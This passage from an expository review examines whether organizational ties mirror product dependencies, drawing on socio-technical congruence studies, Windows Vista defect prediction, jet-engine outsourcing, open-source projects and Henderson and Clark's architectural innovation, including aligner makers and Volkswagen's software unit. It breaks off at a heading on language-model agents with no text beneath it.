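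The two companies made a data storage system and software for cars. Cataldo and Herbsleb counted two developers as having a tie if they belonged to the same team, and in a separate measure if they worked at the same site. For the storage system, they also had comments on change requests and chat logs, which three people coded without knowing the research questions. The outcome was whether developers had to change a file to repair a defect that appeared after release or, for the car software, in late testing. The last two rows use ties within teams:

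| | Storage system | Car software |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114 | 380 |
| Teams | 8 | 37 |
| Sites | 3 in North America | 8 in Europe and India |
| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
| Lowest and highest congruence | 0.156 and 0.421 | 0.009 and 0.891 |
| Fall in probability of a defect from lowest to highest | 18.6% | 7.6% |

These estimates hold other factors constant, such as file size and the number of lines changed. The effects are modest, and the pattern of dependencies among the files predicted defects much better. In the storage system, a file whose related files were closely related to one another had an estimated defect probability of 0.25, compared with 0.88 for a file at the other extreme.

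At both companies, developers also finished change requests sooner when congruence was higher. Each measure of congruence had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in reducing completion time for the storage system and the third for the car software, behind developers' experience.

The results do not prove that better coordination caused these improvements. Congruence within teams is high when a change stays inside one team, and such changes may be easier for reasons that the controls missed. Distance can also have a large effect. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus found that work split between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar work at one site. Cataldo and Herbsleb controlled for whether a request involved several sites, but not for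 every way such work differs from work at one site.

### Dependencies that the code does not show

Cataldo and Herbsleb filled in TD using logical dependencies, also called co-change dependencies, rather than function calls. Two files have a logical dependency if programmers have changed both as part of the same piece of work. Each cell gives the number of times this had happened before the request in question. In their earlier research with colleagues, logical dependencies had predicted coordination needs significantly better than links in the code.

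The comparison of open and company software counted only function calls, and a program with few chains of calls could still have many dependencies of other kinds. MacCormack and colleagues knew of the co-change method but decided against it because projects do not record their changes consistently. Without consistent records, it is unclear how much of the gap in propagation cost would remain if one could count every dependency.

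Change records also show how quickly developers' coordination needs shift. Each month, the average developer of the storage system needed to coordinate with about 27 people, three of them new since the month before. The average developer of the car software needed to coordinate with about 26, five of them new. Congruence within teams fell over time in both projects, as more of the dependencies crossed team boundaries. In the storage project, 18 developers made half of all changes. They increasingly had to work across teams but learned to reach the right people through chat and comments, while the other developers never achieved high congruence that way.

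Old ties can also lose their relevance. In *Decaying Socio-Technical Congruence as a Method to Account for Architectural Changes*, Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley (2009) gave ties less weight as they aged in their calculations for a large open-source community. A small reduction made congruence better at explaining the results.

### Predicting defects in Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether a company's organization chart could help predict which parts of a product would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries (compiled files, such as programs and libraries) in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary, they calculated eight measures. These included the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those engineers who had left the company, the number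 of edits, and the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. Other measures showed how widely the work was spread across the organization.

They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release, and compared the predictions with those of five models that used more traditional information. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that really were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged:

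| Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes to code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Defects found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

To check whether the organizational model worked on new cases, the researchers fitted it to a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. Over 50 trials, its precision averaged 87% and its recall 84%.

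Organizational information was clearly useful for prediction, but this is not a test of mirroring, because none of the eight measures compares the ties between engineers with the dependencies between binaries. One measure, the number of edits, also appears in the rival model based on code changes, so the organizational model's success does not come from organizational information alone. A difficult binary may also attract more engineers and more edits, and fail because it is difficult. All the data came from one product at one company.

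### Larger samples and a failure to replicate

The most thorough attempt to confirm the benefits of congruence found none. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues studied 25 large open-source projects in three-month windows for *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021). They looked for cases where two developers had changed the same file, or different files that depended on each other, and checked whether the two had communicated. A file had high congruence if the developers had communicated in most of the cases around it.

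They repeated the analysis with three kinds of dependency (links in the code, joint changes and similar wording in comments), three records of communication (email, issue trackers and both together) and two outcomes (defects and the amount of code changed). None of the 18 combinations showed a meaningful relationship between congruence and quality. In the detailed analyses of defects, the estimated effects of congruence were centred around zero, with some positive and some negative. File length and the number of developers were much better predictors. Congruence in one period did not predict quality in a later one either.

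Mauerer and colleagues included joint changes, so a poor choice of dependencies probably does not explain why their results differ from Cataldo and Herbsleb's. The records of communication are a more likely cause. In HBase, one of the projects, at least half of the files had no pattern in which the developers had communicated. Some of these developers may have talked in private, or managed without talking, as people in open projects often do. The study also did not measure how long changes took, so it did not test the earlier findings about speed.

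*Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery Reliability in Distributed Open-Source Software Projects* (Adaba, 2026) came closer to testing speed, with a much larger sample. It covers 45,981 bursts of intense activity in 6,401 open-source projects and compares bursts within the same project, so lasting differences between projects cannot affect the result. Congruence, the share of developers with interdependent work who also communicated during the burst, averaged 0.60. The outcome combined how quickly developers resolved issues, how many they closed, and the ratio of closed to new issues.

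Without controls, bursts with higher congruence had slightly better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.11. When Adaba controlled for the amount and complexity of the work and the team's size and experience, the relationship became negative, with a coefficient of −0.137. More complex bursts tended to have lower congruence and worse outcomes, though these effects were small.

Adaba's explanation is that developers communicate more during a burst partly because they are having more trouble. Two people whose changes conflict may exchange dozens of messages and still finish late, while two whose changes fit together may hardly need to talk. If developers communicate most about their hardest work, researchers who cannot fully measure difficulty will underestimate the benefits of communication, and may even find that it looks harmful.

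## When organizations do not mirror their products

In a mirrored organization, people whose tasks depend on each other have ties that help them notice and solve problems. Some organizations do well without many of these ties because they have substitutes, such as broad technical knowledge, a long relationship between two companies, or code that everyone can read and test. Other organizations have more ties than their products seem to require.

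### Firms that know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers buy many parts from specialized suppliers. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, used the history of engine control systems to argue that such firms need to "know more than they make". An engine maker needs to understand how a supplier's part works as well as how it connects to the engine, so its knowledge must extend beyond its own tasks. It needs this wider knowledge because technologies improve at different speeds, so a part that suited the last engine may hold back the next one, and because parts affect one another in ways that nobody predicted. Researchers call a firm that uses such knowledge to coordinate suppliers a systems integrator.

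Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, followed the three companies that dominate the market for large jet engines, anonymized as A, B and C, as engine controls changed from hydraulic and mechanical devices to digital electronics. Company C left the design and manufacture of the hardware to suppliers. It knew little about digital electronics at first, so it was slower than its rivals to follow the new technology and had trouble fitting it into its engines. It built up its own expertise rather than buying a supplier, formed long-term partnerships with university departments and eventually caught up. It wrote the core software that governs the engine but only set the requirements for the software that connects the engine to the aircraft.

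Colfer and Baldwin call this arrangement partial mirroring. The firm does only the tasks in its own module but also knows about tasks outside it. Suppose one firm does {A, B, C} in the six-task example, a supplier does {D, E, F}, and B has a hidden dependency on E. If the firm knows only what the interface specifies, it will probably discover the problem when the finished parts fail to work together. An engineer at the firm who understands E might notice it earlier. Such knowledge is expensive, and Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that partial mirroring costs more to sustain than strict mirroring.

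Most of the evidence for partial mirroring comes from successful firms, but Prencipe cites Akira Takeishi's comparison of Japanese carmakers, which included weaker performers. The carmakers that did better at developing new components had kept knowledge of both the components and the whole car, even where suppliers designed the components.

Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, set out when a systems integrator should be most useful:

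| | Predictable interactions between parts | Unpredictable interactions between parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Separate firms trading in a market (personal computers) | Systems integrator with specialized suppliers (cars) |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Systems integrator with specialized suppliers (drug research) | One firm, or a few with very close ties (mobile phone systems) |

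Cars belong in the upper right because their technology is fairly stable but some interactions between their parts are still poorly understood. The noise and vibration at a given speed, for example, result from the body, chassis, engine and drivetrain together, so no supplier of a single part can control them.

In *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, Mukai (2014) disputes the history behind this theory. Engineers had gradually introduced electronics into engine controls before the supposed start of the digital period. Major advances also came at different times, in engines in the 1960s and 1970s, in controls in the 1980s, and in engines again in the 1990s. If the two technologies never advanced at the same pace, a change from uneven to even progress cannot explain why engine makers loosened their ties with suppliers when they did. Mukai's objection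 concerns why those ties loosened, and engine makers may still have needed to know about parts they did not make.

### When the knowledge is missing

Prencipe's second case concerns the external gearbox, which transmits power from the engine to accessories such as pumps. Its technology had been stable for about twenty years and engineers understood its interface with the engine well, so it seemed an ideal part to outsource. In the 1990s, the three companies developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777:

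| Company | Source of the gearbox | Result | Patent ratio, 1977–1986 | Patent ratio, 1987–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Partner that shared the risks and revenues | Gearbox problems | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| B | Supplier within its own group | Performed well | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| C | Supplier under an ordinary contract | Gearbox problems | 1.15 | 0.96 |

In one of the faulty engines, poorly lubricated bearings seized and two airlines had to ground their Airbus A330s. In the other, debris from bearings led an airline to suspend long transatlantic flights. The new engines were larger, which had created effects that neither the engine makers nor their suppliers could manage. Company C's technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

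Company A's experience is more revealing because its engineers worked in the same place as the supplier's. They had the ties that mirroring requires, but according to Prencipe, the company no longer knew enough about gearboxes to use those ties well.

The patent figures only weakly support this explanation. Each figure is a company's share of the industry's gearbox patents divided by its share of all the industry's patents, so 1 means average specialization. Company C's ratio fell, as expected if the explanation is right, but Company A's rose and ended only slightly below Company B's. The comparison also covers only three engines, so Company B may have avoided trouble for some other reason.

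The Boeing 787 is a better-known example of outsourced design. Boeing gave its main suppliers more responsibility for detailed design than it had on earlier aircraft, and planned to join large, nearly finished sections in its own factory. It delivered the first 787 in September 2011, more than three years late. In its announcements at the time, Boeing cited causes including shortages of parts, suppliers' sections that arrived unfinished, and a strike in 2008. In June 2009, it postponed the first flight because it had to reinforce the area where the wings meet the body, a join between structures from different suppliers. That year it also bought a supplier's factory that made part of the fuselage.

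Many commentators conclude that Boeing outsourced the design without keeping enough knowledge to integrate it. The unfinished sections and the purchase of the factory fit this view but do not prove it. The aircraft's new composite structure and new electrical systems could have delayed the project even if Boeing had done all the design itself. A fault where two suppliers' parts join also does not show that a single company would have found it sooner.

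### Modular products from close-knit teams

Conway's argument suggests that people who can easily talk to one another will produce designs with many connections between the parts. Colfer and Baldwin found four cases in which a close-knit team inside one firm deliberately produced a design with few such connections. In one, open-source developers rejected the Mozilla web browser's code because it was too complex, so a team at Netscape, the company behind the browser, redesigned the code to do the same things with a more modular structure. In another, several departments at Black and Decker worked closely together to design a range of power tools that shared standard components.

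These teams had all the ties the finished product needed and more, and they used them to work out design rules that would let people work separately later. The cases contradict Conway's claim that an organization can only produce designs that copy its own communication structure. But four successes do not show that such efforts usually work, and Colfer and Baldwin say that modules designed within a firm often merge back into one connected system.

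A firm may also keep a modular product in-house for commercial reasons. Burton, Sarpong and O'Regan, in *Architectural correspondence, architectural misting and innovation*, cite IBM, which in the 1970s kept its computers' interfaces secret so that other companies could not supply the modules. The computers' modular structure would have allowed separate firms to make the parts, but IBM did not want to share the business.

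### Close relations between firms

Separate firms can also work on parts that depend heavily on each other. Chrysler first gave the supplier of the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers explicit specifications for the interfaces. The supplier misunderstood some of them, and the design failed. On the second attempt, the two companies' engineers met in person and spoke on the phone every day, and the design succeeded.

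Cooperation of this kind often relies on a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they value the relationship, even if no court could enforce it. If a supplier could gain $10 million once by breaking a promise, and the relationship is worth $2 million a year to it, the supplier gains by breaking the promise only if it expects the relationship to end within five years (ignoring interest). In its agreement with SCI, which manufactured parts for it, Apple made an enforceable promise to buy parts for three years. Other sections of the agreement, which no court could enforce, helped the companies learn whether they could trust each other.

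Engineers at different firms need to understand each other's work as well as trust each other. Toyota, Honda and Nissan set up programmes to teach their methods to suppliers, with clear rules for sharing the financial gains. The B-2 stealth bomber's shape and materials had to work together to avoid radar, and no single firm had all the necessary skills. The firms that developed it relied more on common rules, procedures and systems.

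Chrysler and its supplier had different owners but communicated constantly, so their second attempt is an exception to mirroring only if a tie is defined as having a common employer. Relational contracts also need a willing partner. Polaroid tried to develop the film and batteries for its SX-70 camera with suppliers, but the suppliers were unresponsive, and it eventually designed and made both itself.

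### Open projects

The clearest exceptions come from projects that anyone can join. Colfer and Baldwin classified 18 descriptive studies of open collaboration, most of them about software:

| Result | Studies | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 5 | Modular code that is easy to understand (4); communication that matched dependencies (1) |
| Partly mirrored | 3 | A small core of developers surrounded by occasional contributors (2); mostly solo work, but no communication within pairs (1) |
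| Not mirrored | 10 | Temporary groups working closely in short bursts (5); core developers working on many modules (4); a flawed study (1) |

The ten unmirrored studies make up 56% of the total. Leaving out the one that Colfer and Baldwin call flawed would lower the share only to 53%.

Three features of software help developers do without permanent ties:

- **Shared code.** Developers can read the part they depend on instead of asking its author how it works. In some programming contests, competitors even copy and improve one another's entries.
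- **Visible changes.** A version control system shows what has changed and lets developers restore an earlier version if a change does damage.
- **Automated tests.** A program can run the software after every change and report what has stopped working, so a developer can discover a dependency without knowing whom to ask.

Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, as when ants follow one another's scent trails. Developers coordinate in a similar way when they respond to the current state of the code instead of to messages from colleagues. Colfer and Baldwin note that this works only if people can choose what to do without exchanging information. In the six-task example, whoever does D can read the finished A. But B and C depend on each other, so if two people change them at the same time, each may rely on a version that the other has just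 replaced. Tests would catch the conflict only if someone had written one that covered it.

People working on other open projects still communicate directly, but only for as long as they need to. Contributors to GNU, a large free software project, worked together through mailing lists and instant messages, often in real time. A researcher who looked only for lasting teams would miss these temporary ties.

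### More modular but less mirrored

These results don't necessarily contradict MacCormack and colleagues' finding that open projects had more modular code. Their study compared types of organization, whereas a direct test of mirroring checks whether the people working on interdependent parts of the code have ties to each other.

Both results can be true of the same software. Suppose a company's program has 40 dependencies between different people's files, and 30 of them have matching ties between those people. An open project's version has 10 such dependencies, and two of them have matching ties. The open version is more modular because it has fewer dependencies, but the company is better mirrored because 75% of its dependencies have matching ties, compared with 20% in the open project.

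Colfer and Baldwin classed five of the 18 studies of open projects as mirrored, four of them because the code was modular. Excluding those four leaves only one study that found mirroring and raises the share that found none from 56% (ten of 18) to 71% (ten of 14). The case against mirroring in open projects is therefore stronger if one counts only evidence about who worked on what and with whom.

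Even modular programs usually have a core of files that many others depend on, and open projects often have a core of developers who do much of the work and talk to one another frequently. If these developers mainly maintain the core files, projects could be mirrored only where it matters most. Nobody had tested this when Colfer and Baldwin published their review in 2016.

### When mirroring is more likely

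Stable technology appears to favour mirroring. Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2012), in *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, studied 100 components at three air conditioner makers, and the makers' relations with the suppliers. When the design was stable, the firms shared less information with suppliers of components that depended less on the rest of the product, as the hypothesis predicts.

Supplier relations performed better when the firms shared more information, even for modular components, although sharing helped less with those. A clear interface therefore seems to replace only some of the communication. Comparing whole firms gave no single pattern. Cabigiosu and Camuffo argue that a firm with a more modular product may share less information because it needs less, or share more because good cooperation makes modularity more valuable. Three firms are too few to show which is more common.

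A later study of the same industry by Andrea Furlan and colleagues, which Burton and colleagues summarize, found that buyers and suppliers communicated more when a component's technology was changing, however modular the component was. In *When do product architectures mirror organisational architectures?*, Burton and Galvin (2018) propose a theory in which the efficiency of mirroring depends on the rate of change and the product's complexity. They expect products to go through phases of mirroring and "misting", their word for its absence, so mirroring may be efficient for a product at one time but not later.

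Querbes and Frenken (2018), in *Grounding the "mirroring hypothesis"*, used an NK model to compare organizations that mirrored a product to different degrees. Perfect mirroring did well only for products with many components and low complexity, while imperfect mirroring did better for those with few components and high complexity. This may be because people who overlook some effects can move away from a poor local peak, as in earlier simulations.

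Many real products fall between these two cases. The jet engine that Sosa and colleagues studied was both large and complex, with many components that each depended on about ten others. Its designers could draw no clear advice from the result. The result does show that a mismatch between ties and dependencies is not necessarily a mistake, even in a model where the researchers know every dependency.

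### What would count against the hypothesis

Researchers keep adding to the list of conditions. A 2017 review by Metehan Feridun Sorkun and Andrea Furlan grouped them under six headings, including changes in technology, complexity, rivalry between firms and the cost of transport. If each could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations, and the 142 studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review would average about two per combination. With so few studies to compare, researchers could explain almost any result by pointing to a condition that happened to be present.

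Leo's *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* attributes some departures from mirroring to customers' demands. Among 173 firms that built computers around the same standard design, those whose customers needed high performance or reliability were more likely to avoid standard parts. Leo counts this as less mirroring because the firms could have bought every part they needed on the market. But Leo also argues that these firms adjust the parts to suit one another, which makes the parts more interdependent. A DSM that included these adjustments might show that the more integrated firms did mirror their products.

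The choice of module boundaries can also change the result. *Why Do Product and Organizational Architectures Misalign?* (2017) followed one business program through 13 versions over 60 months. Mismatches increased with routine work when the researchers used the engineers' own modules, but with innovative work when an algorithm identified the modules from the dependencies. The researchers think the engineers had an imperfect picture of the modules and so paid attention to the wrong dependencies.

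The hypothesis is still testable if researchers decide in advance which dependencies, ties and modules to count. The descriptive version would fail if people whose tasks depend on each other were no more likely to have a tie than other people. For instance, the jet engine would have been a clear counterexample if teams had communicated equally often whether or not their components shared a known interface. Shared code should not count as a tie in such a test, because everyone in an open project would then have a tie with everyone else, and no dependency could lack one.

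The normative version of the mirroring hypothesis would fail if projects with many unmatched dependencies did as well as projects that were about as difficult but had few. To test this, researchers would have to choose the projects before knowing how they turned out. A test of partial mirroring would also have to include any firms that paid for extra knowledge and gained nothing from it.

If mirroring holds only under certain conditions, the theory has to predict when it will appear and disappear. For air conditioners, the theory predicts that a firm and its supplier will share more information about a modular component when the component's technology starts to change, and less once the technology settles down. Sharing the same amount throughout would count against the theory.

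## When a product's interaction structure changes

Ties that match a product's dependencies help a firm only while those dependencies stay the same. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguish component knowledge, about how each part works, from architectural knowledge, about how the parts work together. An architectural innovation changes the links between components, so it makes architectural knowledge obsolete while most component knowledge stays useful.

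Such a change can look minor and still hurt a market leader badly. Xerox had invented the core technologies of plain-paper copiers. When competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive model and lost half its market share. Engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, and for years made them with technology licensed from RCA.

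### Four kinds of innovation

Henderson and Clark classify innovations by whether the core ideas behind the components change and whether the links between them change:

| | Core ideas stay the same | Core ideas change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan in place of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning in place of fans |

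Like a ceiling fan, a portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system. But these parts must fit into a small apparatus standing in the room, so motor size, blade size and airflow constrain one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark stress that these are differences of degree. A change to one component, such as a smaller motor, often leads to an architectural innovation.

An architectural innovation changes where the marks fall in a DSM. Suppose the teams {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} from the six-task example start on a new design in which A also depends on E. The first team now needs information from the second, but it has no habit of asking because it never needed any before.

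### Why familiar parts mislead

Henderson and Clark explain the failures of established firms as the result of a long process:

1. When a product is new, firms try many arrangements. Early cars had gasoline, electric or steam engines, and steering wheels or tillers. Firms have to learn about the parts and about ways of combining them.
2. One arrangement, called the dominant design, wins general acceptance. Firms stop comparing arrangements and compete by improving the parts.
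3. Each firm organizes itself around the links it knows. The groups for the motor and the blade of a fan meet weekly. The people who design the controller learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and the housing. These communication channels, information filters and problem-solving habits save so much effort that people stop thinking about them.
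4. The links change. The same groups go on meeting, but they may be discussing the wrong things, and they ignore the information that would tell them so. Because the parts look familiar, the firm treats the new product as a set of improvements to the parts.
5. Even a firm that recognizes the change has to find out which of its channels, filters and habits are out of date, while others still work well. A newcomer also has to learn the new architecture, but it can organize itself around that architecture from the start.

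A firm that concentrates on its product's current architecture can fall victim to a new one that arises elsewhere. Colfer and Baldwin call this danger the mirroring trap and recommend partial mirroring as protection.

Changing a part's material can reveal an unnoticed link between that part and another. In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their usual method to design a hood from a new, stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The method had always worked with ordinary steel, although nobody knew quite why.

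### Five generations of aligners

Henderson and Clark tested their account on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns to silicon wafers by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. A chip may need twenty layers of circuitry, each precisely in line with the one below.

The researchers collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people and sent them written histories of the firms and the technology to correct. The basic technology hardly changed in that time, but the links between components changed four times:

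| Generation | What was new | Leader and share of sales | Share of a leading firm from the generation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the mask's image across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
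| Second stepper | Larger lenses, separate alignment for each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover all sales up to 1986, when the second generation of steppers was still new. Each change brought a new leader, although the established firms had nearly always invested heavily in the next generation. The pattern of decline continued after Nikon's success. In *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, Chuma later linked the falling competitiveness of Japanese firms to their organizations' limited ability to handle complexity.

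### Kasper and the gap

Kasper Instruments sold about half of all contact aligners in 1973. Over five years, its highly skilled designers had reduced the smallest pattern their machines could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. Also in 1973, Kasper became the first company to offer an aligner that could also work in proximity mode, years before most chipmakers adopted Canon's machine.

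Keeping the mask off the wafer prevents damage to both, so more chips come out usable, but the image is blurrier because the light spreads as it crosses the gap. The gap also changes what the rest of the machine has to do. In a contact aligner, the mask and wafer touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel. The gap-setting mechanism separates them only beforehand, while the machine lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, this mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. How well it does this depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

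Kasper treated the new aligner as a routine extension of the old one and only slightly modified the mechanism. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 on had the proximity option, but customers rarely used it because the gap was not accurate or stable enough. When they complained, Kasper mostly blamed errors in their wafer processing, which it believed had caused most problems with contact aligners. When Canon's machine appeared, a team at Kasper judged it by the standards for contact aligners, overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism and called it "merely a copy". Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

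Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and large-scale manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times, so the gap was not the only cause of its failure. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, and most of the interviewees already knew which firms had lost. The study can show how the process works but not how often it happens.

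### Testing other explanations

An established firm may simply have less to gain from something new. If its old machine earns $10 million a year and a new one would replace it and earn $15 million, the firm gains $5 million by introducing it, while a newcomer gains all $15 million. (The incentive changes if a newcomer would launch the machine anyway, because the firm could then lose its $10 million by waiting.) Another possibility is that firms listen too closely to their existing customers, as Clayton Christensen argued in 1997 about makers of disk drives. They may also lack the skills to make the new components. These explanations have different implications:

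| Explanation | Does the firm invest? | If so, how good is its product? |
|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from replacing its own product | Little or late | As good as the newcomers' |
| Existing customers do not want the product | Little, until they ask for it | As good as the newcomers' |
| Missing component skills | Possibly a lot | Worse, because some parts are worse |
| Outdated architectural knowledge | Possibly a lot | Worse, even if the parts are good |

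Many established firms did invest in new technology and still made worse products. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) reviews several such cases. Established makers of typesetting machines invested at least as much as newcomers in three new generations of technology, but their machines were inferior each time. Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975, and Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989, but both companies eventually went bankrupt.

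Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used the data on aligners to separate incentives from ability. An innovation is economically radical if it replaces the old product, and organizationally radical if it makes a firm's skills obsolete. According to AcaWiki's summary, all the innovations in the data were economically incremental, but only some were organizationally incremental. Established firms have good economic reasons to invest in economically incremental innovations, and they did invest more than newcomers in incremental innovation. But when an innovation was organizationally radical, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers', and they invested no more than newcomers did. Henderson infers that they expected poor results. Low investment can therefore result from outdated knowledge rather than being a separate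 cause of failure.

Low productivity does not show whether the firms lacked knowledge of components or of the links between them. Kasper lacked some of both, since it did not know how to build a sufficiently precise gap mechanism. GCA more clearly lacked knowledge of links. It organized its engineers by component, and they could push each component to its limits, but few were responsible for links and they had great difficulty understanding how Nikon had combined the optics with the rest of the machine. Perkin-Elmer's engineers likewise predicted the progress of individual components accurately but missed how better lenses and better coatings together would favour steppers. Kodak's experience fits a lack of component skills better, because its expertise was in film chemistry and digital cameras required electronics.

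Dependence on customers explains little about Kasper, because its customers were complaining about the mechanism it neglected. Incentives mattered more in the disk drive industry. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated a model of competition between drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to innovate before their rivals, but the fear of losing sales of their older products explained at least 51% of the gap between when they and newcomers innovated. Igami's and Henderson's results can both be right, because Igami studied when firms innovated and Henderson studied how productive their research was.

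Wu and colleagues add an explanation that is also consistent with large investments and poor products. A firm may deliberately choose a less promising technology because it suits the firm's factories, sales force or brand. The cash register maker NCR bought a computer company in 1953 and then had it design a machine that used decimal arithmetic, partly because binary machines scared the sales staff. Kodak developed a system that stored scans of film negatives on compact discs. Checking whether a firm knew what its rivals had achieved can help distinguish such a choice from a misunderstanding. Kasper and GCA both dismissed the rival machines that beat theirs as copies, which suggests that they did not know what their rivals had achieved.

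### A mistake that a whole industry shared

Some wrong assumptions about links do not come from one firm's channels and filters. In 1977, experts began to predict confidently that lithography with ordinary light would soon reach its limit, as Henderson (1994) recounts in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*. They used two formulas, in which λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens:

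smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²

The depth of focus is the margin within which the image stays sharp. Experts took k₁ to be 1 and k₂ to be 0.5, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the smallest feature. Dividing the second formula by the first gives 0.5 / NA = 3, so NA could be at most about 0.167. The shortest usable wavelength seemed to be about 0.24 microns, which limited the smallest feature to 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

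The formulas were right, but the other values in them changed. Chipmakers learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, lens makers produced much larger lenses, and better coatings reduced k₁. By 1994 the expected limit was about 0.2 microns. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, one of the technologies experts had expected to replace optical lithography. The experts had mistaken their customers' current needs and their suppliers' current abilities for permanent limits. People throughout the industry made this mistake, so no single firm's structure can fully explain it.

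### Electric and software-centred cars

Carmakers now face changes in both components and the links between them. Thomas and Maine (2019) argue that architectural innovation explains Tesla's success better than Christensen's theory of disruption does. But an electric car also replaces the engine with a motor and a large battery, which makes it partly a radical innovation in Henderson and Clark's table. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of outdated architectural knowledge from those of missing component skills in this case.

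The change in software is closer to Henderson and Clark's idea. In older cars, each electronic control unit runs software for a particular function. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes the shift from these units to central computers that run many functions. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, most older carmakers still organize engineering departments around the former groups of functions, such as engine control and braking. Software for brakes, battery and steering may now share a computer, so departments and suppliers that could once work separately have new dependencies to manage.

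Volkswagen recognized the importance of software early, and in 2019 it moved all its software developers into one unit, Cariad, with talk of 10,000 employees. As Walsroder Zeitung reported in *Volkswagen und seine schwierige Softwaretochter* (2026), the staff came from many subsidiaries and did not work well together, and demands from all over the company overwhelmed them. Late software delayed new models by years and cost billions of euros. Pooling the developers gave them ties to one another, but much of their work depended on people who designed the rest of the car. This fits the idea that a firm can see that it needs new architectural knowledge and still have difficulty building it. Inexperience with software or a badly managed merger of teams could have had the same result, and telling these causes apart would require evidence about who talked to whom.

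Volkswagen has since turned to partners. Industriemagazin's *Volkswagen zerlegt seinen Software-Traum* (2026) reports that a small electric car due in 2027 will be Volkswagen's first model with the electronics and software architecture from its joint venture with Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker. *Volkswagen SSP Will Run on Rivian Software Starting in 2029* (Castillo, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's next large platform is due to use Rivian's software from 2029, while its cars for China keep a separate architecture. A firm that buys an architecture from a newcomer doesn't have to invent one, but its engineers still have to learn how their own components fit into it.

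Established carmakers as a group have held on better than many people expected. MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024) found that claims about the modularity of electric cars and the disruption of the industry were overstated. Firms and the industry had largely kept their structure, and newcomers, including big technology companies, were working with the established carmakers. This is evidence against a general rule that architectural change destroys incumbents, though the carmakers may still have found it hard to adapt.

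Firms that adapted to a new technology have often needed time and knowledge from outside their old specialty. NCR began its own research on electronics in 1938 and survived the end of mechanical cash registers, but only after a deep crisis and decades of restructuring. Company C, the jet-engine maker in Prencipe's study, turned to universities to catch up in digital controls. How much time a firm has to adapt also depends on its challengers. Murmann's framework, which he illustrates with electric vehicles, holds that an incumbent's chances depend partly on how quickly newcomers learn to produce at scale.

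Established firms are often advised to give a radical new technology to an isolated unit with its own incentives, as Kaplan and Henderson note in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*. Such a unit can form new channels and habits without first dismantling the old ones. Ford took this approach with the small group that developed its new electric truck, which InsideEVs' *Electric Trucks Have Failed Spectacularly In America* (2026) covers. The truck will be the first vehicle on a new platform, according to *Ford reveals name, pricing of upcoming electric midsize truck* (2026). If it sells well, Ford will still have to decide whether the rest of the company should adopt the group's way of working.

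## How split work fails among language-model agents

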